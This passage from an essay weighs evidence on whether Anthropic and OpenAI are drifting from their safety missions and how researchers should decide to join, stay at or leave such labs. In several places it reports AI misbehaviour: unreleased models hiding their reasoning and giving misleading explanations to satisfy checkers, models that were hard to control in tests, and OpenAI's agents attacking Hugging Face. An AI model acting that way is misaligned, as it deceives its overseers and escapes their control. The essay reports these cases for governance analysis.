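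Statements that are easy to make should move the estimate very little. If 90% of faithful labs and 80% of drifting labs would publish an essay about the dangers of AI, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, which raises the probability that a lab is faithful from 0.6 to 0.63. Ten such essays would have a combined ratio of 3.2 if they were independent, which is higher than the ratio for the act that required a sacrifice. But a chief executive who has written one essay is likely to write another, so the later ones should count for almost nothing. The same applies to bad news. Zhu counted 56 commitments as weakened, removed or moved in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but these changes all came from one rewrite, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 56.

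An act deserves a higher ratio if the lab gives something up to do it, if outsiders can check it, and if nobody forced the lab to do it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing agreement among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that any lab doing so alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. We therefore learn much more about a lab if it slows down alone than if it asks everybody to slow down together.

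It is best to write the ratios down before the news arrives, because people who already distrust or admire a lab can explain anything it does in a way that fits their opinion.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators.

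The rest of the plan would require little of Anthropic unless others joined in, and the most important governments declined. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said no and China's Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing. Musk's endorsement committed him to even less. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he wrote only "Dario is right".

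The promise about evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders can see whether Anthropic keeps it. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Thezvi calls it an excellent commitment but says neither lab has given evaluators full employee-level access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

The November essay described a larger sacrifice. Besides delaying its next model by six weeks, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei argued six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, and that he said no incident had prompted the delay. The essay appeared 11 days after the share sale, so it can't have been an advertisement for the sale.

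There are reasons not to set the ratio too high. Some of the work protects Anthropic's own property, so a lab that cared only about profit would also want to do it. For example, Anthropic built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. It has paused the general release of new frontier models, but Scripps News points out that it kept releasing models in the months before. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, while thezvi thinks it does so only sometimes.

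OpenAI deserves the same scrutiny, and it may have given up as much through its restraint. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which made the monitored models an estimated 20% more expensive to run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But OpenAI did this after its agents had broken into another company, and a lab drifting from its mission would probably have done much the same to limit the damage. Better evidence came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

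### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some sources thought the problem was fixable and others wanted training to stop. The sources said that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that in some tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control.

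This is alarming evidence about the technology, and it fits what Anthropic employees had said in September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had publicly agreed with him.

It is much weaker evidence about whether either lab is drifting. A faithful lab at the frontier would also have models that frighten its staff, and might well have more staff willing to say so. The labs had not released the models, and a faithful lab would also hold them back, at least at first. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, which does bear on the labs' promises. But this is a prediction by unnamed people, and the published accounts don't say how many of them work at each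 company. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", but this is another statement that is easy to make before the company has to choose.

The table gives rough ratios for the main evidence. They are judgements, and the ranges could reasonably be wider.

| Evidence | More likely from | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | A drifting lab | 1.5 to 2 |
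| Amodei's September call, including the evaluators | A faithful lab | 1 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic delays training and moves staff | A faithful lab | 1.5 to 3 |
| OpenAI denies the Superalignment team its promised chips | A drifting lab | 3 to 4 |
| OpenAI pauses training and holds back a model | A faithful lab | 1.2 to 2 |
| Employees' fears about unreleased models | Neither | About 1 |

From even odds, these ratios put Anthropic between 0.43 and 0.71 and OpenAI between 0.23 and 0.40. The list omits some evidence, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands, which would raise its figure a little, and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, which would raise OpenAI's. Someone who thinks a faithful lab might well have broken the Superalignment pledge could set that ratio at 2, which would raise the top of OpenAI's range to 0.5.

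Even a wide range can be decisive. If Anthropic's remaining promises are worth 6 units, its whole range is at or above the threshold of 0.43. If they are worth only 3, as in the estimate without the pause commitment, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the whole range falls below it. People who disagree about Anthropic should therefore spend less time arguing about the autumn's news and more about what its remaining promises would achieve if kept.

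### When waiting is a mistake

Funders and employees have to act on figures like these, because by the time anyone can judge a lab by its outcomes, they will have nothing left to decide. Whether it is reasonable for them to wait for more evidence depends on what they do in the meantime.

Suppose a supporter's estimate of the probability that a lab is faithful to its mission has fallen to 1/3. Within six months the lab will face a test of its promises that 60% of faithful labs would pass and 20% of drifting ones would. Passing would raise the estimate to 0.6, and failing would lower it to 0.2. On the usual figures, the lab is worth −0.7 at 1/3 and +1.2 at 0.6. The lab has a one in three chance of passing, so a donor who gives only if it passes can expect +0.4, though a single gift accounts for only a share of these amounts. Waiting is clearly better for the donor than giving now. But an employee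 who waits is still helping a project that looks harmful on her own estimate, so she needs as good a reason to wait as she needed to join.

The usual figures may set the threshold too high for an existing lab, because nobody can prevent acceleration that has already happened. If half of A is in the past and all of B is still to come, the threshold is 0.29, and a lab at 1/3 is worth supporting after all. Supporters should also leave out the good that the lab has already done.

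Supporters can avoid drifting along with a lab by deciding in advance when they will review it, what they will check and what result would make them stop. Three years is now too long between reviews. If Amodei is right that the danger could grow sharply within 6 to 12 months, a supporter should look again at least every six months, and also at these points:

- **January 2027.** Anthropic is due to start the training it delayed. Supporters should ask whether it met the higher standards that it gave as the reason for the delay, and whether the outside evaluators agree. A second delay because the safeguards weren't ready would be better evidence of good faith than the first.
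- **By the end of March 2027.** Amodei's November essay says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic's revised bill should match that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar's reply to the essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."
- **Before either lab releases a model of the kind that worried its staff.** It should be able to show outsiders how it fixed the hidden reasoning. Releasing the model without doing so would deserve a high ratio, perhaps five or more, in favour of drift.
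- **October 2027.** This will be two years after OpenAI's deal with the attorneys general. The Foundation's safety committee should have its own staff by then, and more directors who don't also sit on the company's board.

A missed date is also evidence. In the test's example, the estimate for a lab that did nothing would fall from 1/3 to 0.2, but because the lab would have announced nothing, a supporter who only followed the news might not notice.

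## Judging researchers who joined labs that later drifted

Many people who worried about AI took jobs at OpenAI, and some critics say they should never have joined. That is a different complaint from saying they stayed too long, since someone can join for good reasons and still leave too late.

### Four effects of taking a job

A researcher who joins a lab can change the risk of catastrophe in four ways. She does safety work. Some of her work, including the safety work, may make the lab's systems more capable or easier to sell. Her presence makes the lab more credible to other researchers, donors and officials. And she may influence its decisions. She may also be complicit in what the lab does later, to a degree that depends on what she contributed.

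A researcher's contribution depends on her *replaceability*, how far somebody else in the same job would have had the same effect. If the lab would otherwise have hired another safety researcher, she adds only the difference between their work, and she gives up whatever she would have done elsewhere. Her contributions to capabilities are usually easier to replace, because labs employ many people to improve their products. A replacement who cared less about safety might even have advanced capabilities more.

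A famous safety researcher is responsible for nearly all the credibility she lends a lab if it would otherwise have hired someone unknown outside it. Her influence also depends on who she is, since a replacement might never have objected to anything. But she can easily overestimate that influence, because taking part in discussions doesn't mean that she changes the lab's decisions.

Anyone judging a researcher by what a replacement would have done has to imagine the same replacement throughout. If one piece of work is both safety research and a commercial advance, the researcher can't claim that no one else would have done the research but that anyone would have made the advance.

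### Christiano and human feedback

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. He wanted to study what happens when AI becomes too capable for people to check its work. He proposed having AI systems help the human judges, but nobody could test this until the basic method worked. Most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that paying people to rate an AI's behaviour was impractical. He considered starting with simulated ratings, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him to use real people.

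By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, his team had refined the method for language models until it seemed ready to use in products, and some members had begun doing so. His research therefore contributed directly to OpenAI's business.

For about two years before ChatGPT, Oliver Habryka had been telling safety researchers that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Earlier chatbots had said controversial things that their makers couldn't easily prevent, and RLHF gave developers finer control. He thought he was proved right in early 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Others blamed poor training data, since older models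 trained without RLHF had not shown some of the same faults. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to provoke it. The comparison slightly supports Habryka's view, but it relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

In his 2023 assessment, Christiano stood by his work on RLHF. He doubted that ChatGPT owed its success to the technique, and he thought it would be a mistake to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that voters will resent taxes more. He estimated that he had sped AI up by only a few days, but guessed that he was still among the 100 people who did most to speed it up between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten.

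Habryka's figures imply a much larger loss. He put the loss from ChatGPT's release at 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of it to RLHF, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. But that estimate covers the whole method, which many people developed, while Christiano was estimating his own part. How much of that time to count also depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same work.

Habryka complained that supporters of RLHF research were inconsistent. They had told him the work was valuable because others might not do it, and now they said it was harmless because others would have. Christiano answered that RLHF was certain to come once it was worth money, so his team had only made it arrive sooner. He argued that this gave safety researchers an early start on harder problems and did little harm. His answer is consistent because it judges both the benefit and the harm by how much sooner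 RLHF arrived.

He also admitted that the head start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He thought the most compelling argument against the work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, had already spent four years at DeepMind working on learning from human feedback and related methods, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). DeepMind therefore had the expertise while Christiano was at OpenAI, even if it hadn't built a product with it. This suggests that Christiano was at least partly replaceable, which makes both the harm and the benefit of his RLHF work look smaller. It remains uncertain whether the work did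 more good than harm.

Christiano thought critics had a better argument against safety-minded people for helping to train large language models at all, which may have done more harm than their work on RLHF. That criticism applies at least as much to the people who led the training of GPT-3 and went on to found Anthropic.

### Leike and Kokotajlo

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021. When he resigned three years later, he wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do his research. Daniel Kokotajlo joined in 2022 to work on governance, according to Time. After he quit in 2024, he said he had hoped OpenAI would "rise to the occasion" and become more careful as AGI approached.

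The three men needed different things from OpenAI. Christiano needed a few years of support for his research and the freedom to publish it, and he got both. Leike needed support that would grow as AI became more capable, which OpenAI promised but did not deliver. Kokotajlo was betting directly on q, the chance that the lab would keep its promises. The drift removed Kokotajlo's reason for joining and much of Leike's, but very little of Christiano's.

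A researcher's job at the lab also matters. A governance researcher like Kokotajlo adds little to a model's capabilities, so he could reasonably accept lower odds of doing good than someone whose methods were going into products.

### What they could have known

| Joined | What a careful applicant could have learned |
|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI had no shareholders, a record of little more than a year, and a weakening commitment to openness |
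| Early 2021 | It had a for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft, and senior safety-minded staff were leaving |
| 2022 | The people who left had started a rival lab that was also hiring safety researchers |
| 2025 | The board had failed to remove Altman, the Superalignment team had gone without its chips and closed, and OpenAI had proposed to separate the non-profit from the company |

Of these researchers, Leike had the clearest warning when he joined OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft's investment, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic* recounts. They were leaving just as he arrived, and anyone in his position should have asked them why. Still, a person who mainly wanted a well-equipped place to do research could have heard their answer and reasonably joined.

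Fortune (2024) reported an exodus of safety researchers from OpenAI. Besides Leike and Sutskever, it named eight people who had left during that period, including the co-founder John Schulman, whose team Christiano credited with building ChatGPT.

Earlier applicants probably heard only part of the criticism that existed. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, with their equity at stake. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, and only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from the agreement. Its list included Christiano, who confirmed in September 2026 that he had signed the standard agreement but disputes some critics' account of what it meant. A researcher who looked for complaints in 2022 and found few had been reasonably careful, but the lack of complaints was weaker evidence than she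 would have thought.

### The same job in 2017 and 2025

Suppose a researcher with a good reputation in AI safety considers the same job at OpenAI in both years, with the same values and skills each time. Her effect is small compared with the whole lab's, so we can measure it in hundredths of the units used for A, B and D. Assume that in either year her safety work adds 1 and her capability gains subtract 1, after allowing for what a replacement would have done.

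The researcher's reputation helps the lab hire people and raise money. Suppose it makes everything the lab does, good and bad, 1% larger. Her credibility is then worth 1% of the lab's expected value. In 2017, at even odds of drift, the lab was worth +0.5, so her credibility added 0.005. By 2025 she might reasonably put the chance that the lab stays on mission at 0.3, which makes the lab worth −0.9, so her credibility subtracts 0.009.

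Each percentage point her influence adds to q is worth 7 of these smaller units. She might add a fifth of a point at OpenAI in 2017, when the company was small, and a twentieth of a point in 2025, when it was much larger.

| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | +1 | +1 |
| Capability gains | −1 | −1 |
| Credibility | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Influence | +1.4 | +0.35 |
| Total | +1.9 | −0.55 |

She should take the job in 2017 and turn it down in 2025. The 2025 answer is less certain, because her total would be +0.15 if she put q at 0.4. An unknown graduate with the same skills and influence should take the job in 2025 even if q is 0.3, because he lends the lab no credibility and his total is +0.35. Well-known AI safety researchers therefore have more reason than beginners to avoid a lab they distrust, unless their reputation also gives them more influence.

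Employees' influence is hard to estimate. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object have real leverage, because companies fear that employees will come to see them as the bad guys and that hiring will get harder. Three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, seem to have had considerable influence. An admirer quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* credits them with central roles in the staff petition to pace AI development, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and a push for labs to agree on a standard for keeping their models monitorable.

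OpenAI fired all three in the autumn of 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. They believe their advocacy was the real reason. Either way, employees lose their influence when they lose their jobs, which is a reason to choose a low figure for 2025.

### Christiano's return

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation announced that he would also sit on its Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board without a vote. His reasons were much more pessimistic than those he gave in 2017. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce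 this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", almost the same words Kokotajlo had used for the hope he lost.

The balance of the four effects has changed since Christiano's first job at OpenAI. A director does little research, so safety work and capability gains are both about zero, and the decision to join depends on influence and credibility. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. But he can't fully control how others interpret it, and the Foundation's announcement presents his record as a reason to think its governance is stronger.

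Suppose his reputation makes the lab 3% larger and q is still 0.3. That subtracts 2.7, so he has to raise q by about 0.4 percentage points to compensate. An increase that size seems achievable for someone on a committee that can halt a release, but it is far more than most employees could hope for. His return is therefore easier to defend than an ordinary research job at OpenAI in the same year.

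Christiano also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he worked on evaluating frontier models. The Foundation says he will now recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI. If nobody equally good takes over that work, the loss counts against his move. Some critics worry more about how the move will affect what he says publicly. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including the critic and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Others replied that it makes sense for some thoughtful people to speak less freely in public in exchange for influence inside powerful institutions, as long as enough others stay independent.

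### Results, beliefs and conditions

Results are a poor standard for judging any of these researchers. Leike's decision to join OpenAI looks bad given what happened to his team, but it would look excellent if the company's managers had supplied the chips, which was up to them rather than him. People who know the work from Christiano's first period at OpenAI well still disagree about whether it helped, so the results don't give a clear answer there. What happened to these researchers is useful mainly to others deciding whether to accept a lab's offer.

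All three do fairly well if we judge them instead by whether their beliefs were reasonable. Christiano had a specific research plan and joined a lab with no investors. Leike had a warning, but his reason for joining didn't require much faith in OpenAI's leaders. Kokotajlo's reason did, and by 2022 the evidence for such faith was weaker. He passes more narrowly, and it helps that his own work was likely to do little harm.

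A third standard is whether, before joining, someone set conditions for leaving and then kept to them. A research leader could write, for example, that she will resign or complain publicly if her team gets less than half of its promised computing power for six months. Outsiders can check such a condition without guessing what she was thinking. None of the three is known to have published one before joining. Kokotajlo came closest in practice, since he joined out of hope and quit when he lost it. Christiano's first departure didn't test the standard, because he left to do theoretical research. In his 2026 statement, he said the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour it can verify, but he didn't say what behaviour would make him resign.

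Conditions can't replace reasonable belief, because someone can set a foolish condition and keep to it. They are useful as evidence, because a person who has said in advance what would prove her wrong has probably thought about how she might be wrong.

### Motivated reasoning

That evidence matters because self-interest can easily bias people's beliefs about their own work. A researcher with an offer from a frontier lab stands to gain money, interesting problems and brilliant colleagues if she concludes that joining will make the world safer. Her belief may look reasonable because she searched harder for arguments in favor of joining than for arguments against it.

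Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He made his career in universities, so a frontier lab's salary was not the reason. He still grants that people at the labs have real reasons to be there, above all access to information and resources.

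Replaceability is an especially convenient belief for researchers at labs, since it lets them discount the harm of their work and keep their salaries. But people who don't join labs can also have a stake in their conclusions. Habryka had argued against RLHF for years before he assessed its effects, so he had something to gain from being proved right.

A belief that predates the motive can help to answer the objection. Christiano held his main views about human feedback in 2015, before OpenAI employed him, so the job can't have produced them, although it may have made him slower to give them up. An admission that hurts the speaker's own case, such as his factor of 100, can also help.

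Personal sacrifices are better evidence, but mostly about the time when people make them. When Kokotajlo left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though, according to Time, about $2 million of his equity was at stake. It is hard to believe that money was controlling his judgement in 2024, but it could have influenced him more in 2022, before he had lost faith in the company. Leike's departure is weaker evidence because he went straight to Anthropic. The move fits his stated aim of finding the best place for his research, but it didn't require him to question whether safety researchers should work at frontier labs at all.

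The most convincing evidence would be a forecast that a researcher wrote before accepting a job, giving her estimate of q, the influence she expected to have and the results that would change her mind. An informed friend with nothing to gain could make the same estimates separately. If the friend put q at 0.3 and the researcher put it at 0.7, she would have a reason to doubt her estimate while she could still decline the job. Christiano is only three months into his new role, so it would be nearly as good if he listed his conditions now. He would also need to be free to say publicly whether OpenAI had met them.

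## Leaving or staying after a lab drifts

Kokotajlo lost faith in OpenAI and quit, while Christiano went back as a director despite his fears. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). *Exit* means leaving a declining organisation, and *voice* means staying connected to it and pressing for change.

### When leaving works

Hirschman pointed out that people worried about dangerous cars could join together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones. Economists before him had mostly assumed that unhappy customers either went elsewhere or put up with what they got.

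When customers leave, managers learn that something is wrong, and if they care about what they lose, they have a reason to fix it. Exit works best when some customers leave early and the rest are slow to follow, because the firm then gets a warning while it still has the money to respond.

Hirschman's main example of failure was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The government covered the railway's losses, so losing customers hardly affected its managers. The customers who would have complained loudest were also the first to switch to lorries, which left the railway with those least likely to object.

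Voice has a different weakness, since managers can listen politely and do nothing. Suppose a lab's managers would lose 10 units of whatever they care about by giving in to a group of researchers, and 30 if the group left. They have reason to give in only if they think the researchers are more than one-third likely to leave otherwise, so they have no such reason when the researchers would obviously never leave. Encyclopedia.com's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* adds that the threat of leaving can make managers more or less attentive, depending on who is leaving, when, and whether it affects the managers' own interests.

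Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean the attachment that makes people try voice before they leave. It gives an organisation time to recover, but it can also keep people there too long. A customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from bad trains, but a researcher who leaves an AI lab still lives in a world with the lab's AI. Hirschman thought that as an organisation gets worse, people in that position become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst. He had in mind American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign.

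### What funders can withhold

Donors have a lot of influence over a lab that needs their money, but they lose almost all of it once the lab is rich. If Open Philanthropy meant its decision to stop funding OpenAI as a criticism, it could hardly have worked, because OpenAI no longer needed the money and Open Philanthropy gave no public reason.

A donor's exit can make drift more likely, because a charity that has to replace the money may turn to investors who expect a return. Musk's direct donations to OpenAI stopped in 2017, and two years later it turned to such investors, though it would probably have needed them anyway.

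Selling shares puts less pressure on a public company than it seems. Someone who sells Anthropic shares takes no money away from Anthropic, since another investor now owns them. A shareholder who stays has little influence either, because the founders can outvote her. Google has more leverage because it could tie some of its promised investment to safety milestones, though nobody has reported that it has.

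### OpenAI's departures in 2024

By May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their safety concerns had recently left, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team, over alleged leaks. Three months later, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left.

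The clearest result of these departures was more freedom to talk about OpenAI. After the terms of its non-disparagement agreements became public that May, OpenAI dropped them for people leaving and said it would not enforce them against most of those who had already left. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, soon criticised OpenAI publicly. He and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, that OpenAI's complaints about it did "not seem in good faith". But the governor vetoed the bill, and other labs did not necessarily follow OpenAI's example. 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) mentions new clauses gagging staff as recently as that autumn, apparently at Google.

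The departures did not get safety researchers the chips OpenAI had promised them. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a chilling effect on remaining staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks. OpenAI's situation resembles the Nigerian railway's, since the company had plenty of money and applicants, and the people most likely to object had left.

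Some of those who left also strengthened OpenAI's competitors. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, John Schulman went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also joined Murati. In an ordinary market, customers and staff who move to a competitor reward it for being better, but in AI they may also speed up the race. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, says that many people jump from one sinking ship to another. A move can still do good if the new lab is much more careful, but the person moving has to show that it is.

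Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good at OpenAI and doesn't regret joining, but he wishes he had left sooner, since he had been considering it before the board crisis of November 2023. If he had written down a condition for leaving when he joined, he might have decided earlier.

### Three departures in 2026

Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026. His equity would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but this is a weak reason to doubt him because his warning covered both companies.

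The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A similar post by Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. Within roughly two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and politicians in Britain were calling for a treaty or a ban. Amodei published his call for a slowdown the same month.

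It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed people, and the public had turned against data centres since the spring. Lichtenberg also warns of an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread that way as easily as a false one, so we can't judge who was right by the number of views.

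Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it do so later. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had drifted, even though it got more attention from politicians than any earlier resignation. Anthropic also lost little when he left, since a researcher with four months' experience rarely has much influence. Leaving was probably a more effective way for him to raise his concerns than staying.

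Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about a week and a half earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for danger. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He thinks politicians won't restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what is happening inside them, because a lab could lose control of its AI without the public knowing.

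Benton left Anthropic, but he also found another way to influence AI labs. Anthropic lost an experienced researcher, but instead of joining a competitor, he took his knowledge to an organisation that checks the labs. Former employees may go easy on their old colleagues, but they also know which questions to ask.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October after three and a half years there, during which he drafted its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aeroplanes in the air or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges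 nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought the consequences of its errors were becoming more serious.

His complaint was more specific than Coxon's, and OpenAI could fix part of it by hiring different people. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of it "substantial and correct". That is a real concession, but changing how the company works would be harder. OpenAI also lost the person who led the writing of its safety reports, and outsiders depend on those reports being frank.

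### The employees' letter

The largest public appeal by staff still at the labs came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter to the US government, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, soon counted 1,224. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

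The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, ask their own employers for anything, or say what they would do if nothing happened. This made the letter easy to sign, which helps explain why so many senior people did. It also meant a company could support the letter without changing its plans.

The letter may still have had some effect. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to employees' concerns, while they investigated their models' attacks. The attacks would have been a reason to pause anyway, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time. The letter's more lasting effect was probably to show worried employees how many colleagues agreed with them, which they would need to know before making any threat together.

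### What voice can cost

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn had pressed for change from inside the company. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Mikita Balesni denied what he took to be a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. Jasmine Wang thought their colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns could be fired next.

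OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It didn't say what the breach was. Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave the researchers looked like pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person even though it dismissed all three at the same hour. He also mentions reporting that the firings began with a leak investigation, which would fit OpenAI's account better. Outsiders can't tell whether the reasons were pretexts without knowing what OpenAI found. Whatever OpenAI intended, employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong will probably be more careful about what they say to outsiders.

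Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three then wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, urging the company to keep its promise to let outside assessors in. OpenAI said the next day that it was already finalising the contracts. In November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, so Korbak's fear that it would pull back from METR did not come true.

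### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside allies, such as evaluators, academics and campaigners, can't withhold their labour as employees can. But a lab may want their approval, and they can tell the public things the lab would rather keep quiet.

METR had some influence on Anthropic even before it had staff working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research. It also published an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. It would publish another review if the final wording affected its opinion.

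In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), its agreements also let assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The comparison with banks makes both labs' arrangements look stronger than they are, because a bank can't ask its examiner to leave.

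Outsiders have already learned something important from this access. According to 80,000 Hours, a redacted METR report in November covered how Anthropic's AI was helping to build its successor, twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI #194*, thezvi writes that many people moved their forecasts much earlier after METR's findings on the speed of AI research, although he thinks some of them overreacted. Benton thought politicians lacked this kind of information. It is still unknown whether it will change what Anthropic does.

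### The exit threat that worked

The most effective threat to leave in OpenAI's history was the staff letter of November 2023, which helped management by forcing the board to bring back Altman.

Unlike the people who left later, the signatories acted together, wanted one specific thing, had somewhere to go, and made their threat while the board could still change its mind. According to Transformer, four people who were worried about safety, Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike, appear not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI within about six months.

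A threat to leave therefore gives power to whoever the staff support, and that may not be the people guarding the mission. A board that might have to dismiss a chief executive should explain its concerns to senior staff long before then, as far as confidentiality allows. Employees who worry about safety should also avoid leaving one at a time. Suppose OpenAI's managers would have given in to a joint threat from 15 safety researchers. When there were 30, half of them would have had to join the threat. After 14 had left separately, 15 of the remaining 16 would have had to join.

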